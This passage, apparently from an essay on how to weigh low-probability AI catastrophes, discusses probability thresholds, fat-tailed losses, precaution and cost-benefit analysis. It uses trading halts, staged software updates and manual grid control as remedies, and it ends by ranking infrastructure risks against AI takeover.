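In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Monton proposes a simpler remedy, treating very small probabilities as zero whatever is at stake. The idea goes back to the 18th century. According to Kosonen, the naturalist Buffon set the threshold at one in 10,000 because that was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, a risk sensible people ignored. The mathematician Condorcet chose one in 144,768 for similar reasons. Monton's threshold is one in two quadrillion, though he thinks reasonable people can choose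 different ones.

Any threshold has the odd effect that a probability just below it is ignored, while one just above it can still outweigh any sure good if the prize is large enough. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that someone who treats a possibility as having zero probability will refuse any bet on it. Such a person wouldn't pay a penny to insure against it.

The most serious problem is that whether a risk gets ignored depends on how people divide it up, and any risk can be divided into parts small enough to ignore. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe through 200 mutually exclusive pathways, each with a probability of one in 20,000. An analyst who applies Buffon's threshold to each pathway separately ignores all 200, but their combined probability is 200 ÷ 20,000 = 1%, a hundred times the threshold. Kosonen makes the same point with an asteroid that might strike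 between one and two o'clock on a particular afternoon in 2055.

Risks can also be divided among people. In another of Kosonen's examples, someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Each person's chance of being hit is negligible, so if everyone ignores it, the shot seems to benefit them all by giving them a moment of excitement. But the bullet will probably hit somebody. A company that assesses its AI system one user at a time can make the same mistake.

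Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version called *tail discounting*, although they don't endorse it. The analyst ranks possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. The 200 pathways then count together because they all lead to catastrophe. With a threshold of one in 10,000, the analyst ignores only the worst 0.01% and keeps the remaining 0.99% chance of catastrophe.

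But the period still matters, because the grid disaster has a probability of one in 100,000 a year. Tail discounting with Buffon's threshold would remove it from a one-year plan but not from an eleven-year plan. Kosonen shows that tail discounting is also open to money pumps. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise method of ignoring small probabilities leads either to its own fanatical choices or to cyclic preferences.

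A more modest reason for ignoring some tiny probabilities is that the evidence is too imprecise to support them. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes a low objective chance, such as that of a lottery ticket winning, from a low degree of belief that reflects uncertainty about how the world works. A lottery ticket's odds can be known to be exactly one in 100 million. But nobody has evidence precise enough to tell a one-in-10¹⁵ chance of an AI catastrophe from a one-in-10¹⁸ chance, so a decision shouldn't depend on the difference. The probability still shouldn't be treated as zero, because the chance of a mistake in our reasoning about AI is far higher than one in 10¹⁵.

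### The chance of making a difference

A catastrophe can be fairly likely even though one person's effort is very unlikely to prevent it. Kosonen imagines a donor choosing between spending $10,000 on antimalarial bednets, which would save about 2.5 lives, and giving it to AI safety work. Kosonen assumes that the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction is 0.1% over a century, and that $1 billion would cut this chance by a hundredth, or one in 100,000 in absolute terms. The donor's share of that reduction is one in 10 billion.

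There are three possibilities: the catastrophe happens whatever the donor does, the donation prevents it, or it would not have happened anyway. A donor who ignores very unlikely possibilities will ignore the second and buy bednets. Under ordinary expected value, counting only the eight billion people now alive, the AI donation saves about 0.8 lives in expectation, and bednets save about three times as many. Kosonen calculates that the AI donation does better than bednets if more than 25 billion people would live in the far future without a catastrophe. The result depends heavily on the effect of $1 billion, which is assumed rather than measured.

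Ignoring tiny probabilities can also lead to a disaster that nobody wants. Suppose an asteroid is approaching, and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it but together would almost certainly succeed. If every operator dismisses their own small chance, nobody fires and the asteroid hits. Kosonen suggests that people may need to consider what they can achieve together. A reader commenting on *Summary*, a forum post about Kosonen's work, objects that individuals can't choose for others, so it's unclear why the combined probability should matter to them. Ordinary expected value avoids this problem because each operator's small chance counts at its actual size.

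People routinely take precautions that will probably make no difference. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, observes that it's hard to find a principle that rules out work on extinction risks without also ruling out seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies that wearing a seatbelt on one trip may be part of a general policy against a lifetime risk of about one in 100 of dying in a crash. If so, seatbelts don't show that a one-in-a-million chance justifies any sacrifice. But governments also choose policies, so a regulator deciding whether every AI supplier must release updates in stages should consider the rule's total effect over its lifetime.

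### Weitzman and Nordhaus

Economists reached a related problem through climate change. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that under some conditions the expected loss from a catastrophe has no finite value. His "dismal theorem" works roughly as follows:

1. Let y be the growth of consumption, measured on a logarithmic scale. A very negative y means near-total ruin.
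2. In a standard economic model, an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. Its value is proportional to e^(−ηy), where η measures aversion to risk.
3. If y follows a bell curve whose spread is known, extreme ruin is so improbable that the average of e^(−ηy) is finite.
4. In practice, people have to estimate the spread from limited data. Allowing for this gives y a fat tail, in which the probability of ruin falls much more slowly.
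5. The value e^(−ηy) then grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the average is infinite. Taken literally, people today should give up almost everything to secure a little consumption in the ruined future.

More data thins the tail but does not remove it. Weitzman concluded that, for climate policy, this kind of uncertainty can easily matter more than how much economists discount future costs, which had been the main subject of dispute.

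The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem depends on both fat tails and strong aversion to risk. In the standard model, zero consumption is infinitely bad, so even a minute chance of it would justify almost unlimited spending to prevent it, yet nobody spends that much to prevent asteroid impacts. If the worst outcome is finitely bad, the expected loss is finite too.

Nordhaus's point shows that catastrophic risk does not automatically override every other concern. But even a finite answer can depend on the largest loss an analyst includes in the calculation, as it did for the ten operators. Weitzman's lesson for AI is that analysts should report how their answer changes with that limit.

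### Rules that do not rely on multiplication alone

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four main challenges to expected utility: unbounded value, goods that people can't compare, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. All four apply to AI catastrophes. Regulators and philosophers have developed other rules, but these have problems too.

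*Tolerability limits* set a level of risk that is unacceptable whatever the benefits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a risk of death above about one in 10,000 a year as intolerable for a member of the public, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Companies must reduce risks between these levels unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate. A separate guideline for large accidents treats an event that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its probability is above one in 5,000 a year.

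The grid example meets the limit for individual risk but fails the one for large accidents. About 101 expected deaths a year among 400 million people gives each person an annual risk of about one in four million, which is broadly acceptable. But if the allowed probability of a large accident were inversely proportional to the number of deaths, an event that killed ten million people would need a probability below one in a billion a year. The grid disaster is 10,000 times more likely than that. The guideline applies to single industrial sites, so this extrapolation is only suggestive. Still, each person's risk can be the same whether deaths are scattered or simultaneous, so a limit on individual risk is a poor test for catastrophes.

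*Precaution* is useful when probabilities are too uncertain to calculate with. The 1992 Rio Declaration states a mild version, that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that could be serious or irreversible. Stronger versions forbid a technology until someone proves it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong precaution rules out every option, because banning a technology also has risks. For example, if hospitals were banned from using AI, patients could die of illnesses it would have detected. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits precaution to cases in which reliable probabilities are missing, the worst outcome is unacceptable but realistic, and people would lose little by choosing the safer option. Keeping staff able to run a power grid by hand seems to meet these conditions, but banning AI forecasts altogether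 probably doesn't.

*Minimax regret* means choosing the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between an option's result and the best result available in the same circumstances. The losses below are invented and are in billions of dollars.

| Policy | Loss if there is no shared fault | Loss if there is a shared fault | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the shared model as it is | 0 | 100 | 78 |
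| Release updates in stages and keep manual backup | 2 | 22 | 2 |
| Ban the shared model | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Minimax regret favours the middle policy, without anyone having to estimate the chance of a fault. But because the rule ignores probability, it also recommends paying Pascal's mugger. Refusing an honest mugger would mean a regret of nearly 10¹⁸ happy days, while paying a liar would mean a regret of one. Before using the rule, someone has to decide which circumstances are realistic enough to include, and that raises the question of a threshold again.

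### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that governments don't need to settle much of this dispute to set policy. Governments already compare the cost of safety measures with the value of the lives they save. They argue that this method, applied to people alive now, would justify spending far more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. It doesn't require an appeal to vast numbers of future people, which would seem to justify extreme sacrifices today that voters wouldn't accept.

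For example, Kosonen assumes that $1 billion of AI safety work would take one in 100,000 off the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. That would prevent about 3,400 expected deaths among 340 million Americans. American regulators value preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so the benefit would be about $44 billion, without counting foreigners or future generations.

The cost would exceed the benefit to Americans if the money were 50 times less effective. The $13 million figure comes largely from the extra pay that workers accept for slightly more dangerous jobs, and people may value avoiding the collapse of their society differently. Even so, the calculation is a strong argument for moderate spending because it doesn't assume a vast future or rely on an unusual theory of choice.

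### Looking at how AI is embedded

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) object to starting from the worst imaginable outcome. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found that almost none discussed the material, economic or political conditions their predicted futures would require. Many gave probabilities or dates, which the reviewers think make speculation look more precise than it is. They would focus less on the maximum possible harm and more on how AI is embedded in society, including who owns the infrastructure and who depends on it. They argue that attention is limited, so dramatic scenarios can draw it away from present problems.

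Their advice suits non-agentic risks well because people can check now how AI is embedded, for example whether ten grid operators share a supplier and whether staff can work without its model. The review is weaker as evidence about probability. Its search terms included "rogue AI" and "uncontrollable AI", so it mostly concerns machines that escape control, and it left out the books and online essays that contain much of the case for catastrophic risk from AI. Poor arguments for expecting a catastrophe also don't show that it is improbable. An analyst who never asks how bad an outcome could be has no way to decide which dependencies to examine first.

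### A procedure for choosing a rule

No single rule works well in every case, but by applying the rules in a suitable order, an analyst can avoid the hardest philosophical questions in most decisions.

1. Group the risks before applying any threshold. Combine pathways that the same safeguard would address, include everyone exposed, and cover the whole period of the plan. Judge the effect of the whole programme, not of one contributor.
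2. Check what supports the probability apart from the size of the loss. If there is no mechanism, precedent or test result, pay for research at most.
3. Compare the cost with the expected deaths prevented among people now alive, using pessimistic assumptions about how well the measure works. If it passes, adopt it.
4. If it fails, compare the risk with a limit for large accidents that someone set before seeing the estimate. A risk above the limit needs reducing even if the average loss looks small.
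5. If the answer changes with the tail exponent or the largest loss considered, use precaution. Prefer cheap, reversible measures that limit the damage, and check that they don't create comparable dangers.
6. If the case still depends on distant generations, or on a minute chance that the whole programme makes any difference, present it as a moral judgement and limit its share of the budget.

For the ten operators, the third step may be enough. The shared model adds about 60 expected deaths a year, so a safeguard that halved that number would be worth up to $390 million a year at the American value. If repair broke down in only 0.1% of joint failures instead of 1%, the same safeguard would be worth about $43 million a year. A safeguard that costs $40 million a year is worth its cost on either estimate, but one that costs $200 million is worth it only on the first, so the later steps are needed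 to decide.

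## Assess tractability and neglectedness

Work on a risk with a large expected loss can still be a poor use of money if nobody knows how to reduce the risk or if others have already taken the cheap precautions. The AI model shared by the ten grid operators adds about 60 expected deaths a year, but a government deciding where to spend its next $10 million needs to know how many of those deaths the money would prevent.

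### The value of the next dollar

80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, popularised a formula that splits this question into three factors. *Importance* is the good done by removing one percentage point of the problem. *Tractability* is the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in effort would remove. *Neglectedness* is how little effort the problem now receives, and the formula measures it by the proportional increase that an extra dollar buys. Multiplying the three gives the good done per extra dollar, because the units in the middle cancel:

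(good done ÷ % of problem removed) × (% of problem removed ÷ % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

Calculus gives the same result. Let L be the yearly expected loss, R the amount people now spend each year to reduce it, and p(r) the fraction of the loss that spending r would remove. The value per extra unit of spending is L × p′(R). If x = r/R is spending as a multiple of today's level, then p′(R) = (dp/dx) × (1/R). The value is therefore L × (dp/dx) × (1/R), which is importance times tractability times neglectedness.

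Suppose a risk has an expected loss of $1 billion a year, people already spend $100 million a year on it, and another $10 million a year would cut the loss by 1%.

| Factor | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | $1 billion ÷ 100 points | $10 million per percentage point |
| Tractability | 1 point ÷ 10% more spending | 0.1 points per 1% more spending |
| Neglectedness | 10% more spending ÷ $10 million | 1% more spending per $1 million |
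| Product | $10 million × 0.1 × 1 | $1 million of benefit per $1 million |

The extra spending only breaks even, although the expected loss is a billion dollars a year. It would return much more if its effects lasted. A single payment of $10 million that cut the expected loss by 1% for ten years would return ten times its cost, before discounting the later benefits.

Breaking even is also a weak standard for a donor who can give anywhere. At the American value of about $13 million per death prevented, 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million, is worth less than one life a year. Kosonen assumes that $10,000 of bednets saves about 2.5 lives. At that rate, the same $10 million would save about 2,500 lives, provided that bednet charities could use that much.

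The answer doesn't depend on the existing $100 million. If people already spent $1 billion a year and another $10 million still removed 1% of the loss, neglectedness would be ten times lower and tractability ten times higher. Anyone who can estimate directly what the money would achieve can therefore skip the formula. The formula is most useful when nobody can make that estimate, since it may be easier to guess what doubling the number of researchers would achieve than what another $1,000 would.

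Experts in the Delphi study gave lower probabilities of catastrophe in a scenario with cost-effective mitigations, but nobody had specified or priced the policies, so the difference between these forecasts doesn't measure tractability.

### Diffuse harms, missing owners and rivals

One reason to expect low tractability is that many of the harms are diffuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, acknowledges that researchers struggle to study or forecast AI's effects on jobs, equality, education and political radicalisation.

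Governments can tax, redistribute and regulate, but nobody has shown how much any particular measure would lower the chance of a slow collapse. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to spend money on reducing accumulative risk or gradual disempowerment. It is much less serious for infrastructure failures, because engineers can often identify the faulty file, the server that accepted it and the check that would have stopped it.

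A second difficulty is that nobody may be responsible for the whole problem. An electricity regulator can give orders to ten grid operators but may have no power over the company that supplies their AI model. Governments can sometimes close such gaps. In November 2025, European financial regulators designated 19 technology suppliers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as critical to the financial system, which put them under direct oversight. This kind of oversight makes someone responsible for asking what would happen if a supplier failed, but it is too recent to have a track record.

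Competition could also defeat any remedy that slows companies down. Uber's engineers switched off an emergency brake partly because they feared looking worse than their rivals. But most remedies for infrastructure failures require a delay of hours or days rather than a halt to AI development, and a rule that applies to every supplier puts none at a disadvantage. Bengio and colleagues suggest that even rivals share an interest in reporting incidents, and point out that competing aircraft manufacturers pool accident data. A company that learns how a competitor's model failed can fix its own before it fails the same way.

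### Trading halts

Stock markets provide the longest public record of a remedy for fast automated failures. After the flash crash of May 2010, US exchanges began pausing trade in single shares whose prices moved too far. A more elaborate system, called limit up–limit down, replaced these pauses from April 2013. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, explain how it worked at the time:

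1. The system calculates a reference price, usually a share's average price over the previous five minutes.
2. It blocks trades too far from that price. For large companies' shares the limit was 5% in either direction for most of the day, and 10% just after the opening and before the close.
3. If buyers' or sellers' best offers stay at the limit for more than 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses on every exchange for at least five minutes.

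A separate rule stops the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close.

The system faced its first severe test on Monday, 24 August 2015, when bad economic news and turmoil in Asian markets led to heavy selling at the 9:30 opening. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the summary of a research note by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reports that within 15 minutes more than a fifth of the companies in the S&P 500 had fallen at least 10% below Friday's close. There were 1,278 trading halts that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in exchange-traded products, most of which are funds that hold a basket of investments and trade like a single share.

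The market-wide halt didn't trigger because the index it relied on was partly out of date. Many stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange had not yet started trading there, so the index still used their closing prices from Friday. It showed a fall of 5.2%, while the largest fund that tracks it fell by 7.8%. With current prices, the index might well have fallen past the 7% threshold for a halt. Every exchange relied on the same index figure, so the safeguard also had a common-cause weakness.

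Restarting trading caused trouble too. ICI's *Traders, Start Your Engines*, a commentary from the American fund industry's trade association, says the rules made after 2010 had moderated the market's response to the bad news but had not required exchanges to coordinate restarts. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* reports that one market participant told regulators some pauses were too short for prices to settle, so thinly traded shares and funds soon halted again.

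Gerig and Murphy found that 302 of 1,569 exchange-traded funds paused that morning. Funds with the largest jumps in trading were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest. Funds whose prices usually moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as those that followed it least. A rule that treats each fund separately may therefore halt hundreds of similar funds together.

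Exchanges and regulators then repaired the system. A 2016 amendment corrected the reference price for shares that had not traded in an opening auction. Hughes found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that pauses became more than 75% less frequent afterwards. From November 2017, no exchange could resume trading in a paused share until the share's main exchange had held a reopening auction.

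The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) made the limit up–limit down system permanent. It cites evidence that the system had reduced extreme, short-lived price swings compared with the earlier pauses. One analysis found more pauses and cancelled trades in smaller companies' shares than before, though its data predate the 2016 correction. The exchanges had not yet published an analysis of the 2017 changes, so the SEC required regular reports.

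The market-wide halt triggered four times in March 2020, as Covid spread. On 16 March, the index crossed the threshold one second after the market opened. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the halts worked as intended and seem to have calmed the market without causing harm. The exchanges and trading firms in the group were partly judging their own work, but *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, a separate study of March 2020, reaches a similar conclusion. Prices swung more just after trading resumed, but investors also bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest.

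A badly designed halt can make matters worse. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On the first day, the market reached the second threshold seven minutes after trading resumed. Three days later, the whole session lasted about half an hour. Lee and Shen (2016) reported that the regulator suspended the rule because its "negative effect" had outweighed the positive one. The reason may be that trading and volatility rise sharply as prices approach a threshold, which makes the halt more likely, as Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*.

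Financial halts are therefore a qualified success, and it took ten years and several failures to get them right. Those failures were tolerable because prices recovered and markets reopened, but an infrastructure catastrophe might not allow a second attempt. An exchange can also close for 15 minutes while people think, whereas a power grid or an intensive care unit needs something else to take over immediately.

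### Staged updates

If a supplier sends an update to a few customers first and watches for trouble, a fault may harm 1% of them instead of all. CrowdStrike skipped this step in 2024. InfoQ (2026) reports that two Cloudflare outages in late 2025 also followed configuration changes that spread almost instantly across its network. The second outage affected about 28% of the applications behind the network for roughly 25 minutes.

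Some of the best evidence that staging works comes from Microsoft. *Gandalf* (2020) describes a system that monitors updates to the company's cloud service as they spread, identifies the update probably causing any new faults, and recommends stopping it. In more than 18 months of use, no faulty update to the part of the service that runs customers' workloads caused a high-impact outage in Azure Compute, which rents out processing power. About 92% of the system's warnings about such updates were correct. These are one company's results from its own system, and 18 months is a short time to look for rare disasters, but they show that automatic checks can catch most ordinary faults without constant false alarms.

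Cloudflare began a similar programme after its outages, and in May 2026 it announced that it had finished the work that would have prevented both. But it acknowledged that the programme itself had caused an outage that February, when engineers tried to replace a risky manual process with an automated one. Perrow's theory would predict this, since a new safeguard adds new interactions. The programme may still prevent much more harm than it caused, so the February outage doesn't show that the programme was a mistake.

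Staging updates is harder with AI. Pan (2026), a software engineer, argues that staged updates work because ordinary bugs show up as crashes, error messages or delays, whereas a language model can start giving subtly wrong advice while every technical measure looks normal. Pan gives no measurements to support this, but the Cloudflare software that gave every visitor a score of zero failed in much the same way.

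How much this matters depends on how soon predictions can be checked against outcomes. A forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand can be checked the next day, so a trial at one operator would soon expose a large error. But a fault that appears only in extreme heat could pass an April trial and reach all ten operators before July.

The fault tree for the ten operators assumes a 25% chance that all ten install a faulty update before anyone notices. If staging lowered that chance to 5%, it would prevent about 81 of the 101 expected deaths a year, worth roughly $1 billion at the American value. If the fault were hard to see and staging lowered the chance only to 20%, it would prevent about 20 deaths a year, worth roughly $260 million. Either benefit would probably justify waiting a few days between operators. An urgent security patch is different, because the last operators to receive it remain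 open to attack while they wait.

### Other suppliers, stress tests and manual control

Supplier diversity limits how far one fault can spread. The CrowdStrike failure did not affect Apple or Linux computers, or Windows machines that used another company's product. But different suppliers can make the same mistakes. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write separate versions of one program and then ran a million tests. Individual versions rarely failed, but several failed on the same test far more often than they would have by chance.

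Suppose five of the grid operators switched to a second AI model, and each model had a 0.1% yearly chance of a fault that blacked out the operators using it. If the faults were unrelated, the chance of both models failing in the same year would be one in a million, making a region-wide blackout a thousand times less likely than with one model. If a tenth of the faults affected both models, the chance would be about one in 10,000, which is only ten times less likely. A blackout of half the region would become more likely, because either model could cause one, but the other half could help with repairs.

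*Stress tests* assess whether an organisation could survive a specified shock. In 2009, American regulators tested the 19 largest banks against a deep recession and found that ten needed a total of about $75 billion in extra capital. The tests probably helped restore confidence, although the government was also supporting the banks in other ways.

Stress tests depend on someone thinking of the right shock. In 2022, the Federal Reserve's harshest scenario assumed falling interest rates. Silicon Valley Bank, which wasn't yet part of the tests, failed the following March after rates had risen steeply. A useful test for the grid operators would be to withdraw the AI model from all ten for a day without warning. Testing one operator at a time would miss the main danger, which is that no neighbour has power to spare when all ten lose the model at once.

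Manual fallback helps regardless of what caused a failure. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by opening circuit breakers remotely. Technicians drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours, partly because the Ukrainian companies still had equipment and staff suited to manual operation. A more automated grid might have taken longer to restore.

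One example can't establish how often manual control would work, and controlling a whole grid is harder than closing breakers. But the possible benefit is large, because training that halved the chance of staff losing control would halve the expected loss. Skills fade without practice, so a company would have to pay for the training every year, and if it cut the training, it might notice nothing wrong for a decade.

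### Will normal mechanisms handle it?

A reasonable argument against giving this problem special attention is that normal mechanisms will deal with it. The danger of letting one AI system run a power grid or the internet is easy to foresee. Many people already distrust AI and doubt its reliability, so they are unlikely to hand over essential services carelessly. Companies lose money and customers when services fail, and regulators investigate large outages.

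The record partly supports this optimism. Cloudflare changed its procedures within months, and exchanges fixed most of the flaws that the August 2015 disruption exposed. Reliability is also well funded. American utilities invested about $51 billion in local distribution networks in 2023, partly to replace old equipment and protect lines against storms, according to the US Energy Information Administration.

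But in each case, the repair followed a failure. The rules written after the 2010 flash crash dealt well with many of its features but badly with an index that used old prices, even though late openings had distorted the index in the same way during the crash of October 1987. Learning from experience works best when failures are frequent and survivable, so it is least suited to a disaster expected once in 100,000 years.

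Companies also bear only part of the cost of their failures. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost Fortune 500 companies about $5.4 billion in direct losses, more than CrowdStrike's annual revenue. Even if courts made a supplier pay for all the harm it caused, it could pay no more than it was worth, so it has too little reason to prevent the largest losses. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers had predicted some prominent AI incidents of the past year and had known for years how to mitigate them, but that market incentives alone did not lead companies to act.

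A large reliability budget also doesn't show that someone is working on shared AI failures. A utility can spend billions on stronger poles, spare transformers and backup lines. These reduce failures that strike one part of the grid at a time, but they do little if all ten operators receive the same wrong forecast. Some general spending helps with both kinds of failure, such as fuel for hospital generators, which is as useful after a software failure as after a storm.

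Suppose the ten operators spend $5 billion a year on reliability, including $100 million on restoring power without the usual software and $2 million on studying faults in their shared AI model. Another $2 million would increase spending by 0.04%, 2% or 100%, depending on which total an analyst used. The problem would look crowded with the first total and neglected with the last, but the extra money would prevent the same number of deaths in each case.

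### What funders pay for now

Nobody appears to have published a total for spending on common-cause failures of AI in infrastructure. Companies don't usually report this spending separately, and it is often part of larger budgets for software quality, cybersecurity or emergency planning. The available figures cover only small parts of the field.

The UK AI Security Institute runs one of the few programmes aimed directly at this problem. Its *Strengthening AI resilience* announces 20 research grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total. The projects include studies of how automation affects operators' skills, how AI agents behave in telecoms networks, how to use AI safely in high-hazard industries, and how to investigate AI incidents that spread through a whole system. The institute received more than 300 applications, and reviewers shortlisted 82. This suggests a larger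 programme would have found willing researchers, though their projects might not have been as good as the 20 it chose.

Private donors interested in catastrophic risk concentrate on AI, but their published categories don't separate work on AI systems' goals from work on infrastructure or society. The Survival and Flourishing Fund allocated about $34 million in 2025. By a rough count based on the recipients' websites, about $29 million of this was for AI, $2.6 million for biological risks and only about $160,000 for other global catastrophic risks. EA Funds is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and has launched a Transformative AI Fund focused mainly on technical AI safety and AI governance. Governance grants may well cover non-agentic risks, but nobody has published the share that does.

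Societal resilience gets more attention in statements of research priorities than in budgets. The 2026 Singapore Consensus made it a fourth main area of research, alongside assessing risks, building safe systems and controlling them after release. Its contributors concluded that the growth in misuse and malfunctions showed prevention alone was not enough. Their resilience topics include incident reporting, faster patching of critical infrastructure, monitoring of AI agents and better recovery from disruptions. They don't estimate what any of these would cost or achieve, and they note that they don't all agree on how to rank the topics.

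Surveys of specialists are of limited help here. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy asked 53 specialists to rate the importance and tractability of 105 research areas in AI reliability and security. Their ratings can help a funder choose among technical research areas, but they can't show whether that research would prevent more harm than training control-room staff or storing more fuel.

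### When neglectedness misleads

These small figures would make non-agentic risks look attractive if the first money spent on a problem always achieved the most. People often do the easiest and most useful work first, so later spending achieves less. But the formula doesn't work well when nobody has spent anything on a problem, because the first dollar is then an infinite percentage increase.

A problem can also look neglected only because it has been defined narrowly. Suppose it costs the same to help any poor person, and large charities already help millions. Someone could pick one person who receives no aid and call helping that person a separate, completely neglected cause, but it would do no more good than helping anyone else. Similarly, work on AI forecasting failures in the Belgian power grid may receive no funding and still be no better an investment than grid safety in general.

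A crowded field can also contain neglected opportunities. Campaigners for and against nuclear power both add to the total spent on climate change, even when their efforts cancel out. A grid company may likewise spend its reliability budget on whatever failed last year rather than on the most useful precaution.

The most important exception is work whose returns rise with scale. A vaccine brings almost no health benefit until it is finished, so the last dollar spent on developing it can be worth more than all the earlier ones. Several remedies for shared AI failures also need a minimum size. If two grid operators agree to share fault reports, there is one pair that can learn from each other. If ten take part, there are 45 pairs, and the tenth member adds nine of them. A reporting scheme with two members is more neglected than one with nine, but recruiting the next member does more good in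 the larger scheme.

A small donation to an unfinished project can be worth very little unless others will complete it. A funder should ask how large the programme has to be before it works, who else is likely to pay, and whether a smaller version would be useful by itself. Training staff at one grid operator would be useful by itself, since they could at least restore power in their own region. A smaller version of a plan to restart a continent's grid after every operator has lost power may not be useful.

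Early work can also make later work more valuable. Nobody knows how many grid operators already share an AI supplier. A survey might cost little and show where larger sums would do the most good. This is a better argument for funding research now than the low total funding alone. Neglectedness is a fair reason to look at a problem, but funding decisions should then rest on an estimate of what the next project would achieve.

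### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on probabilities of extinction, but they favour many of these remedies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will probably spread through society gradually, as electricity and computers did, and they doubt that it will escape human control. They want governments to focus on resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, because resilience is useful under many assumptions about the future.

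People who disagree about the size of the AI risk can still support the same programme. In the break-even case, spending $10 million a year prevented $10 million of AI-related losses. If the same spending also cut a $2 billion yearly loss from storms and ordinary cyberattacks by 0.5%, it would prevent another $10 million. Someone who accepts the AI estimate would then count $20 million of benefit. A sceptic who thinks the AI risk is ten times smaller would count $11 million, still slightly more than the cost. However, if each extra dollar prevented less loss, the sceptic would stop spending much sooner.

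This argument applies better to some remedies than to others. Manual control, spare fuel and tested recovery plans are useful after many kinds of disaster, but a specialised monitor for faults in one AI model has little value to someone who thinks such faults are harmless.

Resilience can also conflict with other kinds of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that would restrict powerful AI to a few companies, partly because that creates single points of failure. Wider access would reduce dependence on one supplier, but it could also give more people a tool for designing biological weapons. For the ten grid operators, a second supplier probably makes sense because neither model needs knowledge of viruses. A government deciding whether the most capable general models may be openly released has to weigh both dangers. If the first release of a virus could kill millions, recovery is a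 poor substitute for prevention.

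## Rank these risks against those from goal-directed AI

Suppose a public funder has $100 million to spend on reducing AI risks over the next ten years. Its advisers estimate the four risks below, counting only deaths among the eight billion people now alive. All the figures are invented.

| Risk over ten years | Probability | Deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday errors in AI medical software | Almost certain | 1,000 | 1,000 |
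| Infrastructure catastrophe | 1% | 1 million | 10,000 |
| AI takeover | 0.1% | 8 billion | 8 million |
| Accumulative collapse that ends in extinction | 0.1% | 8 billion | 8 million |

The infrastructure catastrophe probably won't happen, but its expected loss is ten times that of the everyday errors. Anyone who ranks the catastrophe above the errors for that reason also has to rank takeover above the catastrophe, because takeover's expected loss is 800 times larger still. Ranking by expected loss can therefore put a recoverable catastrophe above everyday harms but far below extinction.

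Agency doesn't explain this gap. The accumulative collapse requires no AI with objectives of its own, yet it ranks equal to takeover because both would kill everyone. If the advisers had grouped the collapse with the infrastructure catastrophe as "non-agentic risk", they would have hidden an 800-fold difference between the two.

The best way to divide the money depends on how much spending reduces each risk, as well as on expected loss. ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm, according to Saeri and colleagues. If the funder split its $100 million between infrastructure and takeover on that basis, infrastructure would get about $125,000. That split makes sense only if spending reduces both risks in the same way.

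To prevent as many expected deaths per dollar as takeover work, infrastructure work must cut the risk it targets by a proportion 800 times larger. Kosonen assumes that $1 billion would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1%, which implies that $100 million would cut it by about 0.1%. For takeover, that would prevent 8,000 expected deaths. Infrastructure work would need to remove 80% of its target risk to do as well with the same money. If $100 million cut takeover risk by more than 0.125%, infrastructure work couldn't match it even by eliminating its target risk.

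Suppose the funder expects $100 million of infrastructure work to remove 40% of the risk. That would prevent 4,000 expected deaths, half as many as takeover work would prevent. At Kosonen's rate for bednets, the same sum could save about 25,000 lives, so a donor who counts only people now alive would fund bednets instead of either.

### What would reverse the order

Each row of the table below changes one assumption. Unless otherwise noted, each programme is still assumed to remove the same share of its risk.

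| Assumption | Starting value | Value at which expected losses tie | Value at which $100 million prevents equal deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of infrastructure catastrophe | 1% | None; takeover's is 8 times larger even at 100% | 2% |
| Probability of takeover | 0.1% | 0.000125% | 0.05% |
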